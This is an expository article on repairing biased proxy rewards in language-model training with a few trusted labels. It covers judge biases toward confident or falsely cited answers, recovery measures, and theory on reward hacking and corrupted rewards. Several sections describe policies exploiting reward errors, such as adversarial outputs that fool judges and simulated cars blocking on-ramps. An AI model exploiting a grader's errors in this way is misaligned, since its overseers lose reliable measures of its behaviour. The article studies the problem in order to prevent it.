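# Selective correction of a biased proxy reward: how much aligned behaviour it recovers

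## What selective correction of a biased reward is

Selective correction is a method for repairing the signal used to train an AI system when that signal is systematically wrong and reliable judgements are too expensive to collect for every output. Much of the training of a modern language model is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces outputs, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers call the model being trained the *policy*, because it is in effect a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output. They would like to score outputs with the *true reward*, which measures exactly what they want. But computing it might require a physician to read every draft clinical note, and training produces far too many drafts for that. In practice, training maximises a *proxy reward*, an imperfect but inexpensive score computed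 by a machine. The usual proxies are a reward model, which is a network fitted to human preferences, and an LLM judge, which is a language model instructed to grade outputs.

Selective correction keeps the proxy reward and adds a small number of *trusted labels*, which are judgements from a source that the developers treat as correct, such as an expert. The developers get these labels for selected outputs, use them to adjust the proxy reward, and train the policy on the adjusted reward.

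### A judge that overrates confident wrong answers

In 2024, small LLM judges often scored a wrong but assertive answer above a right but hedged one. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) gave judges pairs of answers and varied only the phrases expressing certainty or uncertainty. Meta's Llama-3-8B picked the right answer 77.0% of the time when the phrasing was neutral, but only 52.2% of the time, close to chance, when the right answer was hedged and the wrong one was assertive. The accuracy of OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o fell only from 93.3% to 90.3%.

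Newer judges show little bias towards answers that are merely assertive, but more towards answers with fabricated citations and scholarly jargon. In *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) rewrote wrong answers as definitive statements and right ones as possibilities. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer in 99.0% of pairs, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 92.4% and Google's Gemma 4 26B in 92.8%. When the wrong answers came with fabricated citations and scholarly jargon, the judges' accuracy fell to 78.8%, 71.2% and 51.0% respectively.

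A grader that errs in a few per cent of cases may be good enough for ranking models, but training requires more accuracy because it reinforces whatever scores well, including answers the grader wrongly accepts. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, trained two small open models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know", with various graders supplying the reward. One LLM judge, at its default setting, accepted 70–80% of the untrained models' answers, many of them wrong, and the models trained on its rewards learned to answer every question. One of these models gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 when the same model was trained on the answer key.

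### From comparisons to a trained policy

A reward model is typically a language model with a single score in place of its text output, as *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes it. To fit one, developers show annotators a prompt x with two responses and ask which is better. The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, ties those choices to a score r:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / (exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

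Here σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be preferred, while a response that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and one that scores two points higher has an 88% chance. *Targeting Misalignment* (Liu, Khajavi and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard fitting rule, which is to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the response the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. This average depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt doesn't change it.

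The fitted scores can have the same weakness as a judge's verdicts. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) appended random confidence scores to responses and found that reward models systematically favoured responses with high confidence scores.

An LLM judge skips the fitting, but policy training uses its score in the same way. Training starts from the *base policy*, the model as it stands beforehand, and looks for a policy π that earns a high reward without straying far:

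maximise E(r(x, y)) − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π_base)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities lie from the old ones. The number β is the *optimisation pressure*. When it is large the penalty is light, and training may go a long way in pursuit of reward. (Liu and colleagues, like many others, write β for the penalty weight itself, which is one over the β used here.) Over all possible policies, the objective has an exact solution:

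π_r(y | x) ∝ π_base(y | x) · exp(β · r(x, y))

Each output's new probability is its old probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward, then rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. An output that the base policy never produces still has probability zero, whatever its reward. For any two other outputs, the odds of one against the other change by a factor of exp(β × the difference in reward).

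In a toy case, the base policy gives the right, hedged answer to a question 90% of the time and a confident wrong one 10% of the time. The true reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, but the judge scores them 1 and 2. At β = 3, training on the judge's reward multiplies the odds of the wrong answer, initially 1 to 9, by e³ (about 20), so the trained policy is wrong 69% of the time. Training on the true reward at the same β would have left it wrong 0.6% of the time.

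In *How to post-train on a surrogate*, Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026) base their theory on this exponential form, which they call a simplifying assumption. A real training run takes a finite number of steps on sampled outputs and may end with the model still far from this form.

### Noise and systematic bias

Labels can be wrong because of noise or bias, and only bias calls for selective correction. The synthetic experiment in *ABC-Align* (2026) separates the two. Its true reward is a weighted sum of 20 features. Annotator noise is a new random number in each comparison, large enough to make roughly 30% of the pairs ambiguous. Bias is a fixed change to the weights, so the teacher scores every comparison with the wrong weights. Collecting more comparisons averages out the noise but doesn't remove the bias, because the extra data only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong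 weights.

Suppose careful annotators would prefer a confident answer to a hedged one 40% of the time, but hurried annotators prefer it 60% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a reward model that fits the hurried annotators exactly scores the confident answer 0.41 points higher than the hedged one, when it should score it 0.41 points lower. Another million labels from the same annotators would produce the same error. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) similarly argues that reward models will learn any consistent bias in their annotators. For policy training, *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves that averaging over more trajectories reduces the variance of the training signal but does not change the reward bias.

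Reward models tolerate a lot of random label noise. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) swapped winners and losers at random and had to corrupt 16% of the labels to halve the average margin between good and bad responses for a small network, and 33% for a larger one. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model with half its training labels arbitrary still scored 0.757 on a benchmark where chance is 0.5. But noise can still do harm. At a 50% swap rate, where the labels carry no information, the scores in *Aligning to Illusions* tracked response length instead of being random.

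Consulting more judges helps less than one would hope, because judges tend to make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) gave LLM judges the 84 pairs on which a specialised grading model was most confidently wrong. Of their 252 verdicts, 242 (96.0%) repeated the error, compared with the 50.3% expected from the judges' usual behaviour. Those pairs were selected as extreme cases, but across all of the model's errors, the judges still repeated the error 8.6 to 34.2 percentage points more often than expected. Better judges do not eliminate the problem either. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of the two answers changed 32% of a very small judge's verdicts and 12% to 15% of the stronger judges' verdicts.

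### The correction loop

What is missing is information that does not share the proxy's lean. Selective correction brings it in through four steps.

1. **Choose outputs.** Developers sample outputs from a policy and pick some for inspection. In conflict-aware sampling, for instance, Liu and colleagues pick those on which the proxy reward and the base policy disagree most.
2. **Obtain trusted labels.** An expert grades the chosen outputs. In experiments a *gold reward* usually does this job: a stronger model, or a known function, that stands in for the true reward.
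3. **Change the reward.** They fine-tune the reward model on the new labels, rewrite the judge's grading instructions, or simply overwrite the scores of the outputs they have labelled. In simulated control tasks the object of repair is a hand-written reward function.
4. **Train the policy again** on the corrected reward.

Overwriting scores is exact but changes only the scores of labelled outputs. Fine-tuning spreads the correction to similar outputs, possibly including some that didn't need it. Dandapanthula and colleagues correct the judge before the main training run, then start that run from the untouched base policy. Liu and colleagues can repeat their loop several times, starting each round from the policy the previous round produced.

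Some ways to correct a biased judge need no trusted labels. When Yin and colleagues warned their judges in advance about false authority, Claude's accuracy on the fabricated citations rose from 78.8% to 90.6%, and Gemma's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Such a warning takes little effort and is worth giving, but somebody has to know which bias to name. When Claude instead reviewed its own verdicts for "any systematic bias", its accuracy reached only 80.8%.

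Among these experiments, the best evidence that correcting a few labels can be enough comes from an accident that Yue and Vance investigated. They had made their judges stricter to teach abstention, and one strict judge tended to reject correct answers about the capitals of former states. The Llama model answered twelve such questions correctly among the 750 used in training, and the judge rejected eleven of those answers. After training, the model answered "I don't know" to 98% of held-out questions about former-state capitals that it had previously answered correctly. The researchers then built graders in which they could set the twelve verdicts by hand. With a grader about as lenient as the answer key, the model refused 90% of such questions when all twelve answers were rejected and 5% when all twelve were accepted, so changing 1.6% of the verdicts repaired nearly the whole category. With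 a much stricter grader, the same change reduced refusals from 97% to 31%. The researchers knew which twelve verdicts to change, but someone looking only at overall accuracy and abstention rates would not have, because neither figure revealed the loss.

### Measuring what correction recovers

The natural measure is a *recovery fraction*:

recovery = (corrected − biased) / (true − biased)

Each term is the average true reward that a policy earns after training on the corrected, biased or true reward. Zero means that the correction left the average true reward unchanged from training on the biased reward, one means that it worked as well as training on the true reward, and a negative value means that it made things worse. The measure adapts one that Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* to test how much of a strong model's ability survives when a weaker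 model supplies its training labels. On language tasks, they typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models, and nearly 80% with a modified training objective.

Take the toy question again. The policy trained on the biased judge earns a true reward of 0.309, and the one trained on the true reward earns 0.994. Now let trusted labels bring the judge's score for the confident wrong answer down from 2 to 1, level with the right answer. Both answers get the same exponential factor, the policy keeps its original 90%, and

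recovery = (0.900 − 0.309) / (0.994 − 0.309) ≈ 0.86.

The policy learned nothing and would have scored the same 86% without the training, so a recovery fraction means little unless the base policy's score is given too.

The same thing happens with real models. Dandapanthula and colleagues tested a language model on trivia questions, allowing only two answers per question and computing the trained policy from the exponential formula. When the user voiced a mistaken belief, the original model was wrong on 3.1% of the questions. A judge that rewards agreement with the user raised the error rate to 37.7%, and 256 well-chosen trusted labels lowered it to 2.1%. An error rate cannot go below zero, so the recovery is at least 35.6/37.7, or 94%. By the same calculation, the untrained model's recovery is at least 92%.

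We can compute this kind of lower bound only because the value of perfect performance is known here. In general, the denominator requires a *ceiling*, a policy trained on the true or gold reward, and many studies never train one. Liu and colleagues raised the gold reward on a helpfulness task from −2.32 to 3.36, a large improvement, but without a ceiling we can't tell how much of the gap it closes.

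A ceiling run does not always give a usable denominator. In one of Yue and Vance's datasets, the Llama model trained on the answer key earned a true reward of 59.8, below the 61.2 it earned when trained on the lenient judge, so the denominator is negative. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) declares the measure this fraction derives from invalid in such cases. In another dataset the two scores were 83.7 and 81.7, so a half-point change in a corrected run's score would shift the fraction by 25 percentage points.

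### What decides the answer

How much aligned behaviour a correction recovers depends on whether the trusted labels cover the harmful errors, whether those labels are right, and whether the retrained policy finds new errors in the reward.

The errors are hard to find when the base policy rarely makes them. In the trivia experiment, 97% of the labels on ordinary samples from the base policy went to correct answers. After 256 of these labels, the error was still above 33%, a recovery of at most about 13% with the same labelling budget.

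The human judges in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* were 87.3% accurate on neutral answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones, but they had a reference answer to check against, which an expert reviewing new work may lack. Experimenters often use another LLM as the trusted source of labels, and LLMs repeat one another's confident mistakes. A model's own majority answer is even easier to obtain, but *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) shows that when the majority is wrong, the error in the reward grows with the strength of the consensus.

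New errors are the hardest of the three to rule out, because they can also affect the reward used to measure recovery. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained policies against judges that reason before they grade. The policies scored well with a separate gold-standard judge by learning to write adversarial outputs, which also did well on a public benchmark. A recovery fraction computed from that gold reward would have been misleadingly high.

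## How errors in the reward turn into behaviour

A proxy reward can score almost all of the base policy's outputs correctly and still train the policy to misbehave, because the few outputs it scores incorrectly may be the ones that score highest.

### A hundred rare bad answers

Suppose a base policy gives a good answer to some question 99% of the time and spreads the other 1% evenly over 100 bad answers, so each bad answer turns up about once in 10,000 samples. The true reward is 0 for the good answer and −1 for a bad one. The proxy also gives the good answer 0 but gives every bad answer +1. On samples from the base policy, the proxy is right 99% of the time and its average error is 0.02.

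Under the exponential formula, the good answer keeps its weight of 0.99, because e⁰ = 1, while the combined weight of the bad answers grows from 0.01 to 0.01 · e^β. Their share of the trained policy is therefore

share = 0.01 · e^β / (0.99 + 0.01 · e^β)

At β = 5, the bad answers have a total weight of 1.48, compared with 0.99 for the other answers, so they make up 60% of the policy's probability. At β = 8, their weight rises to 29.8 and their share to 97%.

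If trusted labels correct 90 of the 100 by setting their scores to −1, those 90 have almost no probability under the policy. The other ten still have a combined weight of 0.001 · e^β, which gives them 13% of the probability at β = 5 and 75% at β = 8.

| Bad answers corrected | Bad share at β = 2 | Bad share at β = 5 | Bad share at β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9% | 60% | 97% |
| 90 | 0.9% | 13% | 75% |
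| 99 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 23% |
| All 100 | 0.1% | 0.007% | 0.0003% |

The same ninety labels give a recovery fraction of 78% at β = 5 and 22% at β = 8. In both cases the corrected policy is worse than the untrained one, which gives a bad answer only 1% of the time. At β = 5, even one missed answer out of a hundred leaves the policy worse than it started.

The harm from the remaining errors depends on their base probability multiplied by e^β. Removing nine tenths of that probability offsets an increase in β of ln 10, or about 2.3, so ten uncorrected answers at β = 8 do as much harm as a hundred at β = 5.7. We therefore can't tell much about recovery from the number of corrected errors unless we also know which errors remain and how strongly training will optimise the reward.

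The example assumes that developers overwrite scores one by one. Fine-tuning on a few labels might correct all hundred answers if they shared a feature, such as an invented citation.

### The exponential cost of an error

The same reasoning works for any error. The proxy is the true reward plus an error, so its exponential splits into two factors:

π_proxy(y | x) ∝ π_true(y | x) · exp(β · error(x, y))

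Training on the proxy produces the same policy as training on the true reward, except that each answer's probability is reweighted by the exponential of β times the error. In the example, training on the true reward at β = 5 would give the bad answers 0.007% of the probability. The proxy scores them 2 points too high, which multiplies their odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000, and raises their share to 60%.

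Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derive an exact expression for the true reward lost in this way, and an upper bound on it:

loss ≤ β · W · (standard deviation of the true reward) · (root-mean-square error of the proxy)

Both averages are over samples from the base policy. If all rewards lie between −B and B, the factor W is at most e^(2Bβ). A proxy with a small average error is therefore safe to train on when β is low, but the guarantee weakens exponentially as the penalty is relaxed and β rises. In the example with the hundred bad answers, the root-mean-square error is 0.2. The bound then reaches 1, the largest possible loss, at β of about 1.7, and above that value it no longer limits the loss.

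The reweighting factor and the bound grow exponentially, but the loss levels off once the bad answers take up nearly all of the policy's probability. For some errors the loss is negative. For example, a proxy that doubles every true reward has the same effect as doubling β, so the policy gets more true reward than it would with the correct scores.

These results also assume that training reaches the exact optimum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested how close real methods come on prompts designed to elicit harmful replies, scoring safety with a learned reward model. The theoretical maximum gain was 2.764. Best-of-N sampling, which draws N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, reached 2.722, while the best runs of two common reinforcement learning algorithms, GRPO and PPO, reached 2.117 and 2.084. The exponential formula therefore describes best-of-N well but reinforcement learning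 only roughly, and reinforcement learning may exploit an error less fully than the formula predicts.

Averaging several reward models reduces the loss if their errors average out to zero. The same paper proves that the remaining loss shrinks with the square root of the number of models, but it leaves systematic bias, which averaging does not remove, to future work.

Fitting a reward model to comparisons can also create an error of this kind even when every label is right. Suppose annotators compare good answers with good ones and bad with bad, but never good with bad. Adding any constant to the scores of all the bad answers then leaves the score difference within each pair the same, so the Bradley–Terry fit doesn't change. Monteiro Paes and colleagues warn that this can happen when an AI labels the easy pairs and humans judge only the hardest, which is a natural way to use fewer trusted labels.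 In the example, trusted comparisons among the hundred bad answers could rank them perfectly and still leave them all above the good one. To prevent this, developers need some comparisons between good and bad answers, or trusted scores on an absolute scale.

### Errors that need no correction

Many errors never affect the policy. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which ones do by following the policy through training. Their theory covers a single prompt with a finite set of outputs, and it assumes exact gradients and very small steps. In the simplest case each output has its own adjustable parameter, and that parameter changes at the rate

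probability of the output × (its proxy reward − the policy's current average proxy reward)

An output that scores below average loses probability, so it often doesn't matter exactly how low the score is. If the proxy had given the bad answers −0.5 instead of −1, it would have been wrong about all hundred, but at β = 5 they would have received only 0.08% of the policy's probability. Developers can check whether a score is below average without any trusted labels, but they can't conclude from this that the error is harmless, because the underrated output may be the best one available. In a real network, a low-scoring output can also gain probability because it resembles outputs that score well.

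Shang and colleagues also classify errors on improbable outputs as benign, which seems to contradict the example. The difference lies in how long training lasts. Their proposition compares a policy trained on the proxy with one trained on the true reward, and says that up to training time T no set of outputs will differ in probability by more than ε, provided that

initial probability of the misjudged outputs ≤ 2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T))

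Here Δ is the largest error and B, in this formula, is the length of the longest feature vector, which is 1 when each output has its own parameter. The allowed probability shrinks exponentially with training time. For the hundred bad answers, with Δ = 2 and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, the guarantee holds only until T = 0.23. This is conservative, since solving the training equation for this case shows that the bad answers reach half of the policy's probability only at a time of about 107. They do eventually reach it because nothing in this setting penalises distance from the base policy, so an error on a rare output is harmless only if training stops early enough.

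Some errors in the reward speed up training. For example, the best answer might have a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer 0.8, and all other answers −1. If the mediocre answer is much more likely at the start, training on the true reward first concentrates the policy on it, and progress then stalls because the policy rarely produces anything else. In simulations by Shang and colleagues, wrongly scoring the mediocre answer −1 sent the policy straight to the best one. They prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best answer becomes rarer at the start. By the same mechanism, an error that gives a bad answer a middling proxy score can hold up training, even though the best answer still scores highest.

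A correct trusted label can therefore slow training, for instance by correcting a mediocre answer's unfairly low score. The experiments on partial credit are consistent with this. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, to satisfy two formatting constraints at once. When the model initially met one constraint far more often than the other, giving half a point for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only complete success could teach it both. The result was reversed for some other constraint pairs, so initial success rates alone do not determine which scheme is better.

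Shang and colleagues tested whether this theory can predict which reward models will train well. They modified the usual accuracy measure to ignore ranking mistakes in which the wrongly preferred answer scores below the policy's average. They then trained four language models of 1 to 3 billion parameters with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the gold reward. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than plain accuracy did, but the rank correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. Giving less weight to improbable outputs did not consistently help. The below-average test is an easy way to set aside errors that probably don't need a label, but it only weakly predicts how well a whole reward model will perform.

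### A correlation that breaks down

Developers choose a proxy because it seems to track what they want. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore defines reward hacking for proxies that have a positive correlation r with the true reward on the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

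The example of the hundred bad answers does not meet the first condition, because both rewards vary only between good and bad answers, in opposite directions, so their correlation is −1. The example fits if the good answers are split equally into adequate ones, which both rewards score 0, and excellent ones, which both score 1. Bad answers still have a true reward of −1, and the proxy now gives them 2. The correlation on base samples is then 0.83, which would look reassuring in a validation report. The base policy's average true reward is 0.485. Training at β = 1 raises this to 0.66, because the policy shifts towards excellent answers. At β = 5, bad answers make up 75% of the policy's output, and the average true reward drops to −0.50.

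Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the gain in true reward over the base policy:

true gain / σ_true ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain / σ_proxy − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

Both r and the standard deviations σ are calculated from the base policy, and the bound holds only if the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. The χ² divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from the base policy. It equals the average ratio of new to old probability over the new policy's outputs, minus one. For the modified example at β = 1, the bound guarantees a gain of 0.14, and the actual gain is 0.18. At β = 5, the bound is negative, so it does not guarantee any gain.

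This suggests penalising χ² instead of KL, which grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio and so penalises outputs that become vastly more common only lightly. In tasks with many steps, the penalty should also apply to the situations the policy reaches, not only to the actions it chooses there. In a simulation of insulin dosing, slightly smaller doses at each step led to very different glucose levels.

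In a traffic simulator, the researchers used average speed as the proxy for short commutes. The trained cars blocked the motorway's on-ramps, so traffic already on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them waited indefinitely. True reward (in thousands) fell from −2.28 for the base policy to −57.38. With the best penalty it rose to −1.15, compared with −0.93 for a policy trained on the true reward. The best penalty achieved 84% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic control and 86% in insulin dosing, but only 21% in a pandemic simulator. These percentages are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose each penalty's strength using the true reward. For a language model, the χ² penalty scored 16.94 and the KL penalty 16.81, a smaller difference than the spread between KL runs. Both beat the base policy's 16.37, while training without a penalty scored 9.16.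 The language model experiment had no policy trained on the gold reward for comparison because, under enough optimisation pressure, policies hacked that reward too.

### What has changed since the 2022 curves

The best-known measurements of this effect date from 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward and trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on its labels. As they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold score first rose and then fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the base policy, and fitted constants a and b, the gold score followed

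- d · (a − b · d) for best-of-N sampling
- d · (a − b · log d) for reinforcement learning.

Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. The KL penalty worked like stopping early and didn't improve the gold score at a given distance from the base policy. Gao and colleagues suspected that this result depended on their training settings. Their best-of-N runs reached a KL of about 10, while the trained policies in the original example have a KL of 2.1 at β = 5 and 4.3 at β = 8, so the example doesn't assume extreme optimisation pressure.

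Gao and colleagues also show why random noise alone is unlikely to explain the fall in gold reward. If the proxy is the gold reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of gold reward on average, so gold reward rises more slowly than the proxy but does not fall. They attribute most of the decline to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. They used the gold reward itself to label the training data, so their curves do not include the further harm from biased annotators.

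Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the 2022 reinforcement learning curve to these algorithms' win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round helps less.

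The 2022 study found no clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, in which the achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that training may use. They tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation. The rule implies that going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the achievable gain by only about 41%, even if K grows to match. It also gives developers a way to set the pressure, since K should grow only with the logarithm of the amount of data. Allowing more than that risks overoptimisation.

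The theory behind the rule assumes that developers choose which pairs to label without any information about the rewards. In selective correction, they choose pairs using the proxy's scores, which carry such information, so the theorem's limit on what M comparisons can achieve does not apply.

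## What trusted information recovery depends on

Selective correction needs information that the proxy reward doesn't contain, because a biased source can produce the same labels whether they are right or wrong.

### Two worlds with the same labels

The hurried annotators in the earlier example prefer a confident answer to a hedged one 60% of the time. In one possible case, careful annotators would also prefer it 60% of the time, so the hurried ones are unbiased. In another, careful annotators would prefer it only 40% of the time, and hurry adds 20 percentage points. The hurried labels have the same distribution in both cases, so a reward model fitted to them favours the confident answer in both, which is right only in the first. More labels of this kind or a better algorithm can't help, because the labels would still have the same distribution in both cases.

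Labels from careful annotators do differ between the two worlds, and relatively few are enough to tell the worlds apart. The chance that most of m careful labels point the wrong way is at most e^(−2m · 0.1²), by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far a sample average strays from its mean. The 0.1 is the distance of 60% or 40% from an even split. About 115 labels reduce this chance to at most 10%.

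In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues prove a general version of the argument. In their model, an agent moves between states that each have a true reward between 0 and 1, but the reward it observes may be corrupt. In one example, a house robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. They measure *regret*, how much less true reward an agent earns than the best agent that knows which world it is in.

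The proof pairs every world with a mirror image in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption changes so that the observed rewards stay the same. The agent therefore behaves identically in both worlds, and its true rewards in the two add up to 1 at every step. For example, if the shower has a true reward of 1 and everything else has 0, a robot that spends 80% of its time in the shower earns 0.8 per step in this world and 0.2 in the mirror world. Splitting its time evenly guarantees 0.5, the most that any strategy can guarantee. In general, if every combination of true rewards and corruptions is possible, any policy's worst-case regret is at least half the largest regret any policy can have.

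### Assumptions that lift the impossibility

Assuming that corruption is rare is not enough to prevent high regret, even alongside other favourable assumptions. Everitt and colleagues suppose that at most q of the risky states are corrupt, that the agent can reach any state and stay there, and that high true rewards are common. Under these assumptions, they construct cases in which the average regret per step is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, two of them corrupt, the regret is 0.99 out of a maximum of 1.

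This happens both to an agent that maximises observed reward and to one that treats observed reward only as evidence about true reward. The second agent cannot learn which states are corrupt, so it settles on the state whose observed reward looks most promising, and that state may be one of the two. Developers who know that their judge misgrades at most 2% of outputs, but not which ones, are in much the same position. Some methods for choosing examples instead assume that the observed reward is always close to the true reward, but all of the paper's motivating examples violate that assumption.

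What does help is a second way to observe each reward. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only while it is in that state, so no other observation ever contradicts an inflated reward. With *decoupled* feedback, it can learn about one state while it is in another. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether showering is useful. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward in finite time if, for each state, at least one of the following holds:

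- The agent can observe the state's reward from a safe state, where observations are known to be correct.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q states, so that the correct observations outnumber the corrupt ones.

With one corrupt state, three observation points are enough. The average regret per step then falls to zero over time.

An LLM judge that sees only the answer is close to the ordinary case, because the fabricated citation that misleads it is part of the text it is grading. An expert who looks up the citation has evidence from outside that text. The same benefit is harder to get from a majority vote among judges. The theorem requires every non-corrupt observer to be right and fewer than half of the observers to be corrupt, but LLM judges tend to make the same mistakes. If a citation fools most of them, adding more judges also adds more corrupt observers.

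Everitt and colleagues discuss forms of decoupled feedback, of which occasional careful evaluation by a human is the closest to selective correction. Their guarantee covers errors that depend on where the agent is when it receives the evaluation, but not errors made by a supervisor who misjudges the situation, so the trusted labels still have to be correct.

The same paper offers a partial remedy for agents without a second source. *Quantilisation* means choosing at random among all states whose observed reward exceeds a threshold, instead of going to the highest. If high rewards are common and a share c of all states is corrupt, a suitable threshold keeps the average regret at or below

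1 − (1 − √c)²

This is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 at 1% and 0.40 at 5%. The method limits the harm without identifying any errors. It has to spread its choices over different states, because randomising over actions can fail when many actions lead to the same corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues show that in that case a softmax policy, which makes an action's probability grow exponentially with its estimated value, spends nearly all its time in the corrupt state. The exponential formula for policy training has the same weakness if many different outputs exploit one error, as the hundred bad answers did.

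### What it is worth to know where the bias is

Trusted labels are scarce, so developers want to know in advance where the proxy is unreliable. In *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, Gaikwad (2025) tries to calculate how many labels this knowledge saves.

In the model, a share α of contexts (prompts, for a language model) is hard. The same one of two actions is better in every hard context, but which one is unknown to the learner. The better action is worth 1/2 + γ and the worse one 1/2 − γ. The labels there favour one action with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is the size of the bias. In all other contexts, the actions are equally good and the labels are coin flips. A policy that always picks the worse action in hard contexts loses 2αγ on average compared with the best policy, and no policy can lose more.

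Gaikwad derives the lower bound from the fact that only labels from hard contexts carry information about which action is better. Among Q labels for randomly drawn contexts, about αQ are of this kind. If the labels lean one way in one world and the other way in the other, then in at least one of them

chance of picking the worse action ≥ ¼ · exp(−αQκ), where κ = 2ε · ln((1 + 2ε)/(1 − 2ε)) ≈ 8ε²

This version uses the standard constant of ¼. Gaikwad uses ½, which is too large even for a single label from a hard context. At ε = 0.1, such a label is wrong 40% of the time, but Gaikwad's formula implies at least 46%.

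For the upper bound, Gaikwad adds an oracle that flags hard contexts. The learner collects labels only in flagged contexts and follows the majority label. By Hoeffding's inequality, the majority of m labels is wrong with probability at most e^(−2mε²), and the learner must draw about m/α contexts to find m flagged ones.

Suppose 5% of contexts are hard (α = 0.05), the bias is ε = 0.1, and developers want to reduce the expected loss to a tenth of its maximum. The learner must then pick the worse action with probability at most 10%. With the oracle, about 115 labels from flagged contexts are enough, and finding those contexts takes about 2,300 draws. Without the oracle, the lower bound rules out success with fewer than about 226 labels.

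The paper's abstract describes a much larger difference. It says that a learner without the oracle needs a number of samples exponential in nαε², whereas a learner with it needs only on the order of 1/(αε²). Our own check of the bounds does not support this. The exponential in the lower bound limits how fast the error can fall as labels accumulate. Solving for the number of labels gives

Q ≥ ln(2.5)/(ακ)

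which is also of order 1/(αε²). If the bias shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, both the 226 and the 115 grow about a hundredfold. The two bounds therefore show no exponential advantage for the oracle.

A flag can still greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If a learner cannot recognise hard contexts and labels each context only once, coin flips dilute the lean from ε to αε, or half a percentage point. By the same Hoeffding calculation, the learner then needs about 46,000 labels instead of 115. Labelling the same contexts repeatedly would reveal which ones lean and bring the requirement back to the order of 1/(αε²), although with a larger constant.

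The theorem's lower bound on loss also cannot hold when hard contexts are rare. Gaikwad concludes that a learner with too few labels loses at least γ/5 on average. But at α = 0.05, even a policy that is wrong in every hard context loses only 2αγ = γ/10.

The model has a more basic problem with the direction of the bias. Gaikwad compares biased feedback to a broken compass that points the wrong way in certain regions, but whether the oracle is useful depends on whether the compass is stuck or reversed.

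In the two-world case, the labels favour the same action whichever action is better. The hurried annotators, for example, prefer confidence 60% of the time in both worlds. The flagged contexts are also the same in both worlds, so the oracle shows where the feedback may be wrong but not which action is right. No number of biased labels closes the gap, with or without the flag. The lower bound above does not describe this case, because a learner that receives identical labels in both worlds never improves.

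Gaikwad's lower bound uses a model in which the labels are reversed, so they favour the worse action in each world. These labels are still informative, because anyone who knows they are reversed can choose the other action. But a learner that follows the majority label becomes more and more certain of the wrong action.

The proof of the upper bound uses neither model. It assumes that γ is larger than ε, so the labels in flagged contexts still lean towards the better action and following the majority works. Collecting enough of these labels would therefore work even without a flag. The two theorems describe different sources of feedback, and the second does not show how to close the gap in the first. The revision of 15 September 2025 still claims the exponential barrier, and its abstract doesn't specify how the labels lean in each world.

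One of the paper's smaller results does hold for every kind of bias. An oracle that only processes labels already collected adds no information about which world is real. For example, the proxy's disagreement with itself cannot show whether the proxy is right.

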